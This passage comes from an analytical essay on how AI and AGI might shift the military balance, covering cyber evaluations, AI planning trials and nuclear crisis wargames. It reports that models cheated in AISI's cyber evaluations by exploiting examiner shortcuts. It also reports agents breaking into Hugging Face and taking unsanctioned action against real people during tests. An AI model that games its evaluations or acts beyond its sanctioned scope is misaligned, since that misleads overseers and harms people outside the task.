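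*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written by four OpenAI employees, argues from history that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Inventors made the marine chronometer for merchant ships, but it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine extended the reach of European armies. A sceptic could answer that the atomic bomb, a particular weapon, changed the balance of power more than quinine did.

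### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), RAND testimony to a Senate subcommittee, is the best-known list of what AGI might do to national security. Mitre said AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

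Two of his five problems, which he calls wonder weapons and systemic shifts, bear directly on the military balance. The remaining three mainly concern other dangers. AGI might teach non-experts to make weapons, it might act independently with nobody controlling it, and the race to build it might make governments nervous enough to start a war.

A wonder weapon would emerge suddenly and give a large advantage to whoever had it first. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that exploits the enemy's software flaws so well that the enemy cannot strike back through cyberspace. Even this would not be a decisive strategic advantage, since the victim might still have nuclear weapons. In his spoken testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon by letting military operators experiment with the models. That advice is sensible, and it suggests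 that people know little about what such a weapon would be.

A systemic shift would come more slowly, as the United States, its allies and its rivals all adopted AGI on a large scale. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose research on earlier military innovations suggests that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts need separate forecasts. A wonder weapon might follow its milestone within months, but it depends on one state being well ahead. It also may not require AGI, since Mitre's example mainly involves hacking. A systemic shift does require broad ability, and it would probably lag its milestone by years. A forecaster who writes "AGI in 2031, military effects soon after" may be combining the date for a systemic shift's milestone with the lag for a wonder weapon.

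James Fearon discusses both problems in his chapter for Perry World House and thinks neither is likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. His main reason is that a state able to destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. This argument is strong for conquest but weaker for a dispute over a reef or a blockade, where both sides might be unwilling to use nuclear weapons and conventional forces could decide the outcome.

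### Four military competitions

Mitre expects a systemic shift to work through the "building blocks" of military competition. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) examines four of them: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

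The clearest result concerns quantity. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example, in which 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheap ones. Each of the better aircraft is nine times as lethal. RAND uses the Lanchester square law, a set of equations from the First World War era in which

fighting strength = quality × number²

The smaller fleet has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger one has 950², or 902,500. The larger fleet wins, and if both sides fought to the end it would have about 300 aircraft left.

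The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Three Mustangs per jet would have been enough to cancel it. RAND's researchers think nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

AI matters here because it could make large numbers of aircraft cheaper. A robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as an aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A side that bought three times as many aircraft at the lower price would match an enemy whose aircraft were nine times as lethal, while spending about a third less. If both sides spent the same amount, the expensive aircraft would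 have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal to match the cheaper ones.

The calculation slightly overstates the cheap fleet's advantage. Both fleets in RAND's example are autonomous, so the better aircraft would save on pilots too, and the difference in price might be smaller. The square law also applies only if all the aircraft can fight at once. Cheap drones that lacked the range to cross the Taiwan Strait, or airfields to take off from, would not add to the fleet's strength.

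In the contest between hiding and finding, RAND expects AI to help the hider more than many people assume. What RAND calls "fog of war machines" could run swarms of decoys, send fake radio traffic, and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The report also uses an argument about computational limits from Geist, one of its seven researchers. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly, though approximate methods often work well enough on ordinary ones. The finder's lack of data is a firmer obstacle, and it also protects mobile launchers.

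RAND expects less change in command. Senior officers now set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, because each level knows things the other does not. AI would make both levels more capable without removing this difference in knowledge. In cyberspace, AI might eventually help defenders more than attackers by writing software with fewer flaws, although an enemy who took control of an AI security monitor could gain access to everything it protects.

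| Competition | Change that RAND expects | AI ability that it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity against quality | Large numbers of cheap robots gain value | Reliable piloting, plus cheap production |
| Hiding against finding | Deception becomes more systematic | Coordination of many decoys and units |
| Command | The present mixture of central and local decisions survives | Broad judgement, close to AGI |
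| Cyber offence against defence | Defence may gain in the long run | Excellent programming |

The last column is an inference from RAND's findings, and it weakens the case for AGI. Three of the four abilities are fairly narrow, and the one that looks most like general intelligence belongs to the competition in which RAND expects the least change. Supporters of the AGI milestone can reply that no single competition decides a war. To benefit from cheap robots, a state must design them, write doctrine for them, train units and reorganise its supply system, all within a few years. Burdette and colleagues say that the US military may have to change important parts of how it operates. AI that could do most staff work would make that easier.

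### Turning AGI into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, warns that building AGI would not automatically give the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. That requires AGI that can do specific valuable tasks, and do them more cost-effectively than the alternatives. CNAS says this conversion might sometimes prove unworkable.

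The condition about cost matters more for a systemic shift than for a single weapon. A defence ministry could afford to overpay for a few dozen AI campaign planners, but not for AI in every depot and maintenance office. How far AGI spread through the armed forces would therefore depend on its running cost, which most AGI forecasts omit.

CNAS proposes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

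- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Only one of these is directly military, and some could weaken a state that builds AGI. The state could lose control of its own AI, for example, or its society could break down under mass unemployment.

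CNAS also describes four successive phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. These phases are more useful than a single arrival date because they show which state is ahead. But CNAS adds that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable.

China may not be aiming for the same milestone. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. If China concentrates on useful but less capable systems, its armed forces could improve a great deal without AGI, and a forecast conditioned on Chinese AGI would miss that improvement.

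OpenAI's paper covers some of the same topics but starts from what states do. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and describe three ways AI could alter relations between states. AI could change states' ability to use or deter force, the resources their power depends on, and how well they understand their rivals. For each, the paper lists technical questions that AI companies could help answer. One is whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster.

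Their most striking example concerns submarines. Suppose that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, but sensing would already have reached the level otherwise expected 50 years after that submarine retires.

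People disagree about whether AI can speed up science that much. The paper quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. It also quotes the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories. Undersea sensing needs sea trials as well as ideas, so a tenfold speedup there looks high.

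Pruet and colleagues also suggest that it hardly matters for policy whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten, because security institutions take longer than either to change. That is reasonable advice for a minister deciding whether to begin reforms, but their own example suggests that the timing matters for a forecaster. If the tenfold speedup began in 2038 instead of 2030, undersea sensing would make 28 years' worth of progress between 2030 and 2040 instead of 100.

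CNAS treats AGI as something a state either has or lacks, at least for the sake of argument. The OpenAI paper is about AI capable of broad cognitive work, but it does not depend on an AGI threshold. It therefore supports the claim that breadth matters, but does not show that the date of AGI is the right date to forecast. CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, and neither document includes probabilities or lags.

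### When would AGI have arrived?

Even specialists find it hard to predict when AGI will arrive. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". The volume that RAND prepared with Perry World House lets each contributor define the term. In one chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. In the next chapter, Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from existing language models to superintelligence. This broad usage suits his argument, which he intends to apply at every level of ability, but forecasters could not safely combine Brundage's date with Fearon's account of the consequences.

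Some people think AGI has already arrived. At the start of the year, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She did not think the dispute was worth much effort, and wrote that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down".

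Uneven progress across jobs makes the date of AGI more uncertain. A hypothetical forecaster might expect AI to match human professionals at programming in 2026, logistics in 2028, intelligence analysis in 2029 and campaign planning in 2035. With these same beliefs, the forecaster would date AGI to 2029 if it means matching people at most of these jobs, and to 2035 if it means matching them at all four.

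There is some evidence that AI abilities advance together. Pruet and colleagues report that new models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the company that reaches one threshold first will be the first to reach many, and "general ability" will be a fairly good summary of where a country stands. But companies train and test their models on these tasks. Pruet and colleagues also say that progress has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, which few military decisions have. They give special attention to "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as cybersecurity.

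Uneven performance is a bigger problem in war than in an office, because an opponent will look for the weak points. Weisiger expects that an early military AGI might outperform people on average and still have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. A company can keep a person on hand for the few cases in which its software fails, but in war the enemy may make those cases come up every day. AGI good enough for the economy could therefore arrive years before AGI that commanders would trust in battle.

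### Ships, drones and munitions

Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work. Fearon imagines an AGI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. He writes that somebody would still have to turn the ideas into factories and production processes, and then make thousands of further decisions before an armed force could use the result.

Production also limits what the better force can do once a war has started. Weisiger points out that when advanced armies fight, firepower is so great that no system survives for long, and that any technology that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both armies answered drones with jamming and simple netting. An army that relied on AGI would therefore need a constant supply of new equipment, and the rate of resupply would cap its advantage. If RAND's finding holds and large numbers of cheap aircraft beat small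 numbers of good ones, the state with more factories also has an advantage that better software may not overcome.

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra agreed that many disagreements about AI come from different views on how much AGI would speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing. Analysts who expect AGI to build robot factories within a year or two can treat its arrival as the start of a military transformation, while those who expect it to stay mostly in data centres will see it as one useful input among many.

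### Self-sufficient AI

Self-sufficient AI is a stricter milestone that includes physical work. Cotra proposed it in her January 2026 essay, first published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her test is whether the AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to do their own repairs, mine quartz for new chips and build new sources of power.

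The definition requires deployment as well as ability. If AI could run a power grid through robots but people still did the work, the milestone would not have been reached. Cotra counts this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate the production of AI soon after they can. Anyone who doubts this has a substantive disagreement with her about the future, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

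Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, is far more doubtful. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from different views of robots. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI would make them useful quickly. Timothy Lee points to hands, which need delicate touch, and to reliability. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. He compares humanoids to a sidewalk delivery robot that he saw working well six years earlier, which needed no great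 breakthrough but still isn't everywhere.

He also raises tacit knowledge, which workers have but textbooks leave out. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on such work because automating it is profitable, and that future systems will be good at learning by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for chipmaking, where demand is enormous, than for a plant that makes a few hundred missile motors a year.

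Conditioning on self-sufficient AI almost completely resolves the objection about production, because a state with such a system could make drones, ships and ammunition with hardly any workers. But Cotra devised the milestone to think about AI taking over the world, and it is too strict for rivalry between states, since China and the United States both have large workforces and neither has to plan for an economy without people.

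Weaker versions fit the military question better, and Cotra herself says that one or more of them will probably matter more for policy. One version is an AI that runs an industrial society by directing people through cameras and earpieces. Timothy Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousands Cotra suggests. That difference is enormous for a small group of machines trying to survive alone, but a great power already has tens of millions of workers.

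### How fast industry could grow

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to quantify the physical side. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and call their paper a rough research note. They describe three stages: AI first directs human labour, then robot factories run themselves, and finally production shifts to nanotechnology, like the assemblers that Gubrud described in 1997.

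The first stage needs no new robots. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates its effect on physical output as follows:

| Source of growth | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |
| Total | About 10 times |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down. These factors are guesses, and the total is sensitive to them. If each gain were half as large, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5-fold. That would still be a larger increase than most countries achieve when they mobilise for war, though it would need raw materials and machine tools as well as good instructions.

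Later growth depends on how quickly the stock of robots doubles. Forethought expects this doubling to be slower than progress in AI. AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years. Building a robot factory also takes longer than copying a trained model.

Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a more recent interview, uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. If labour were free, the economy could double roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and output would grow tenfold in a little over three years. But free labour is a demanding condition, because it assumes robots whose arrival is in dispute.

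Annual doubling of robot production roughly fits Timothy Lee's views. Cotra put current production of humanoid robots at around 10,000 a year. If production doubled every year, the total would reach 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to robots on that scale. The two mainly disagree about when the doubling starts and whether today's robots are good enough to count as the beginning. The number of robots could also grow faster than the economy at first, because existing car and electronics factories could switch to making them.

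The size of a country's industry at the start matters as much as the date. If output doubles every year, a state that starts a year after the leader, but with twice as many factories as the leader started with, is level with it. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country with a quarter of the world's industry would pass all the others combined in less than two years if its output doubled annually, but only if theirs didn't grow. Rivals would have strong reasons to copy the technology or build their own, so the size of the lead could matter more than the doubling time.

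### Doing more with existing forces

Supporters of the AGI milestone have a good reply to the objection about production. Armed forces already own thousands of aircraft, ships and missiles, and better software could make them more effective long before new factories open. Under Lanchester's square law, a fleet's strength is roughly proportional to the quality of its aircraft and to the square of their number. Doubling the quality of every aircraft would therefore double the fleet's strength, the same gain as adding about 41 percent more aircraft. Increasing the number able to fly has a larger effect than improving quality by the same proportion. For example, if better maintenance and supply raised the share of a hypothetical fleet that was ready to fly from 50 to 75 percent, the fleet would have 2.25 times the strength without any new aircraft.

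This example is the best argument for choosing a milestone based on broad ability rather than superhuman skill in one area. The largest gain comes from ordering spare parts and scheduling mechanics, which is ordinary skilled work that AGI would do by definition. An AI that was superhuman at air combat but useless at logistics would not produce that gain. Mechanics would still have to be available to do the repairs.

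Planning may also bring sudden gains. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive until an opponent thinks several steps ahead. If one side's AI can look further ahead than the other's, it can set traps that the other side cannot see. Small improvements in planning might then make little difference for years and a large difference soon afterwards. Weisiger doubts that intelligence can give such an advantage in war. Opponents deliberately make themselves unpredictable, and even Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was a gamble that a faster Allied response could have ruined. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

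Software can also partly make up for a shortage of factories in a long war. If a country builds *P* drones a month and loses a share *r* of its fleet each month, the fleet settles at *P* ÷ *r*. With 100 new drones a month and losses of 10 percent, the fleet settles at 1,000. Better tactics that cut losses to 5 percent would raise it to 2,000, as would doubling production. But the enemy will try to push losses back up and can use better software of its own to do so, whereas a second factory keeps producing until the enemy destroys it.

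The length of the war affects which date a forecaster should use. In a war of a few weeks, the two sides fight mostly with what they already have, and Weisiger expects many of the benefits of AI's speed to be available well before AGI. In a war of several years, the more useful date is when AI can direct ordinary workers in building weapons, and many definitions of AGI do not require that.

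## The case for narrower capabilities: cyber operations and strategic planning

If some military benefits of AI will come well before AGI, a forecaster can leave AGI out and estimate when the abilities that produce those benefits will arrive. Supporters of narrow milestones tie each forecast to an ability that affects the balance being forecast. A forecast of the cyber balance, for example, might depend on when AI can break into networks and stay inside them. A nuclear forecast might depend on when it can track submarines, and a conventional one on when it can steer drones through jamming or plan a campaign.

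AI's abilities are uneven, so AI may hack at an expert level years before AGI arrives, and may not show good judgement about a hostile government until years after. In that case, a forecaster who conditioned everything on AGI would date AI's effect on cyber operations too late and its effect on strategic planning too early.

Narrow milestones are also easier to test. An examiner can build a network, have an AI attack it and record how far the AI gets. With AGI, people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a model qualifies.

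### A testable cyber milestone

A useful cyber milestone would be AI that, given only a target and a goal, breaks into a defended network without human help and keeps its access while professional defenders try to remove it. A forecaster could make this checkable by requiring the AI to succeed in half of all attempts and keep its access for 30 days. Those numbers are arbitrary, but they would let two people agree on whether AI had reached the milestone.

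The requirement to persist matters most for war. A criminal can steal data on the day of the break-in, but a state usually wants its access to still work when a conflict begins, which may be years later.

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework covers part of this with its "Critical" threshold, which applies to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in September that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had reached that level. The definition does not mention staying inside a network once defenders are looking for the intruder.

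### What the evaluations have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for such task lengths fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

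Progress outpaced even the faster trend. Going from 16-minute to eight-hour tasks takes about 4.9 doublings, so at 4.7 months per doubling, the trend implied that models would reach eight hours in about August 2027. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and it succeeded on every attempt. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the set can no longer measure the upper limit of the best models' abilities. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them, but it also capped the models at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which lowered their scores.

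Cyber ranges are closer to real operations. They are simulated networks in which a model starts with a foothold and must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

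Neither range has security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from an earlier version's results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but an air-defence command would be a considerably harder target.

Results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that evasion remains difficult. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 85 to 100 percent on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evasion. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but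 the two companies may mean different things by "hardened", which is a good reason to specify the required defences in the milestone.

| Part of the milestone | Best evidence | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Astra's 100 percent on short tasks in finding and exploiting them | Largely |
| Exploiting them to move through a network | Both AISI ranges completed | Yes for weakly defended networks, not shown for hardened ones |
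| Keeping access against active defenders | Astra's 52 percent on short evasion tasks | Not shown |

The scores can also overstate a model's hacking ability, because a model can raise its score by finding a shortcut the examiners missed. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Exploiting an examiner's mistake is, however, somewhat similar to hacking.

Unplanned incidents on real networks also provide evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These incidents show that AI can attack live systems without a human directing each step. They also show a risk for militaries that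 use it, since an AI that chooses its own targets could start a crisis its owner did not want.

### HAWK and the autumn's attacks

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to check that a message or software update really comes from its stated author. HAWK was meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength. For a scheme rated at 128 bits, that would cut an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is impossible, to about 2⁶⁴, which is expensive but feasible for a large state. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

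This is impressive evidence about the first part of the milestone. Experts had looked for such a flaw and missed it, so the model did more than repeat known techniques quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the balance between states. No armed force relied on HAWK, because nobody had deployed it, and publishing the flaw helped defenders by keeping a weak standard out of use. If an intelligence agency had found the same flaw ten years after governments adopted the scheme, and kept it secret, it might have been able to forge software updates for its rivals' systems. That discovery would have taken the same skill, but its military value would have come from secrecy and the rivals' dependence on the scheme.

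Attacks in the field look more ordinary. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

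The centre can count only the attacks that someone notices, and careful state operations are the least likely to appear in its figures. Still, the finding suggests that the first to gain are poor states and criminal groups that lacked skilled hackers. Cheaper hacking does less for the United States, China and Russia, which already employ many such people. It saves them money but adds little to what they can do. So far, AI has narrowed the gap between strong and weak attackers more clearly than it has changed the balance among the great powers.

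### From access to military effect

Breaking into a network is not enough to win a military campaign. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments attribute to Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a Viasat satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. But Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

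A cyber operation changes what a state can win only if it disables something important, at a moment when other forces can take advantage, and for longer than the victim needs to recover. AI might help with all three, for example by maintaining access to hundreds of networks at once, which no human team could do. But an attacker still has to know which targets matter, such as the computer that the enemy's fuel deliveries depend on, and the evaluations do not test for that.

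Defenders gain as well. AISI's engineers had several models check the institute's own research platform for weaknesses. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The engineers could follow the path once they saw it but doubted that a routine review would have found it. An organisation that runs such checks before its enemies do can fix the flaws first. To give defenders that head start, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers and then to a programme for defensive use.

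How much the head start is worth depends on how fast the defender can make repairs. Suppose a state's defenders get a new AI model *g* months before its rival has an equal one, and they need *p* months to find and fix the flaws it reveals. They are then exposed for

*p* − *g*

months, or not at all if *p* is smaller. A software company that repairs its products in weeks would be safe with a lead of a few months. An air force that needs a year to certify new software for a radar would not.

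AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a rough value for *g*. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. For the air force in the example, a lead of four to seven months leaves five to eight months of exposure.

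But leads measured in months can hide large differences in ability. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
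| Complete attacks on that range, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Flaws in a browser component turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

In a network without defenders, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is nearly as useful to an attacker as one that succeeds in seven. The weaker model needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and the stronger model needs two, but making 22 attempts is easy. Against defenders who notice failures and tighten their security after each one, the attacker might get only one good chance. So the American lead may be larger against military networks than against badly run companies. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is consistent with this. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 had, but it produced no verified successes on Irregular's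 hardest set of problems.

None of these figures measures China's cyber force. Chinese agencies may have models they do not publish, or may use American ones. A state can benefit from an AI that reaches a milestone without having built it. Anthropic recently caught an Iran-linked actor using Claude to gather data on US naval forces. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), Anthropic reported that the same actor had told Claude to look for weaknesses in ships' communications equipment.

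In a 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argued that AI would soon transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and that those who moved early would gain. He urged the US government to prepare now instead of waiting for more general AI. Test results since then have largely supported his timing. They provide less evidence about how much early movers would gain, which depends on whether they can keep their access to a rival's systems. If a state that leads for six months can plant access that survives after its rival catches up, a short lead has lasting military value, and something like the "splendid first cyber strike" in Mitre's testimony becomes conceivable. But the lead is worth only about six months of spying if the rival's own AI finds and removes the intruder.

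Keeping access against active defenders is therefore the best single cyber milestone for forecasting the military balance. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its cyber ranges, and forecasters would learn more from those results than from another perfect score on a range without active defences.

### Producing plans quickly

"Strategic planning" covers two different abilities. The first is quickly producing workable plans that match aircraft, weapons, fuel and timings to a task. The second is judging how an adversary will respond. AI is already very good at the first in trials, but the evidence on the second is thin and mixed.

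In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described a trial in which AI took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. Per plan, the AI was about 400 times as fast. He added that not all of its plans were viable. The US Air Force later reported better figures from DASH, a series of experiments with software for the officers who direct air battles. The best software's recommendations were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time. Human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

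These are narrow successes at a task armed forces do constantly, and they did not require anything close to AGI. But a plan counts as viable in such a trial if the force could carry it out, which doesn't show that it would work against an enemy who has thought about it.

Producing plans faster also moves the bottleneck to the people who have to find the faulty ones, because they still work at human speed. If 97 percent of plans are valid and a staff receives 50, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 78 percent (1 − 0.97⁵⁰, if the faults are independent).

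Targeting in actual wars has run into this problem. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, finds possible targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards, according to Defense One (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Anthropic's Claude has been part of the system since late 2024 and that commanders can now ask for target lists by category, such as radar stations. The Decoder reports that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note identifying one as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. On his account, there were too few trained people to check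 the lists, and a better model would relieve that shortage only if commanders trusted the model to check its own work.

### Judging an adversary

The most detailed evidence on judgement comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions without numbers. Only some scenarios had a deadline.

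| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79 percent |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against a copy of itself.)

In the games without deadlines, the models predicted one another fairly well. On Payne's scale, where full nuclear war scores 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models predicted badly when an opponent's behaviour changed. GPT-5.2 played with restraint in open-ended games but ruthlessly when a deadline meant certain defeat. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a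 strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini once noted that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real attack, but still forecast only a threat just before the nuclear strike that destroyed it.

A good average score is a poor test of strategic judgement because most days in a crisis resemble the day before, and a model can be right about those days by predicting more of the same. It can score well this way and still fail to predict when the opponent will do something new, which matters most to the outcome of a war.

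In 21 games, the models also never chose any of the eight options that involved some degree of concession. Payne finds this puzzling and rather alarming. The behavior may have less to do with strategy than with how companies train models, or with the game having a winner.

The experiment is small, and GPT-5.2's reversal rests on only twelve games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would still occur about 3 percent of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so some of the effect may come from the scenarios themselves. The opponents were other language models, which may be easier or harder to read than human leaders. All three models are also now old. The results are useful mainly for showing what a test of judgement would have to include, and they are weak evidence of what the latest models can do.

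Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared how language models and human national security experts responded to the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by the scenario's wording. They also could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which a real planner must be able to do.

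AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, as Alexander noted, and many of those questions are about what governments will do. This is one good reason to expect faster progress. But a planner needs answers to conditional questions, such as how Beijing would respond to a blockade, to a missile strike and to doing nothing. Only one of those will happen, so examiners can score only that forecast and will never learn whether the others were right. An AI might acquire excellent strategic judgement some time before anybody could demonstrate it, and a cautious government would not rely on that judgement until somebody had. The date when an AI reaches this milestone in strategic planning may therefore matter less than the date when commanders believe it has.

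### The Chinese ship

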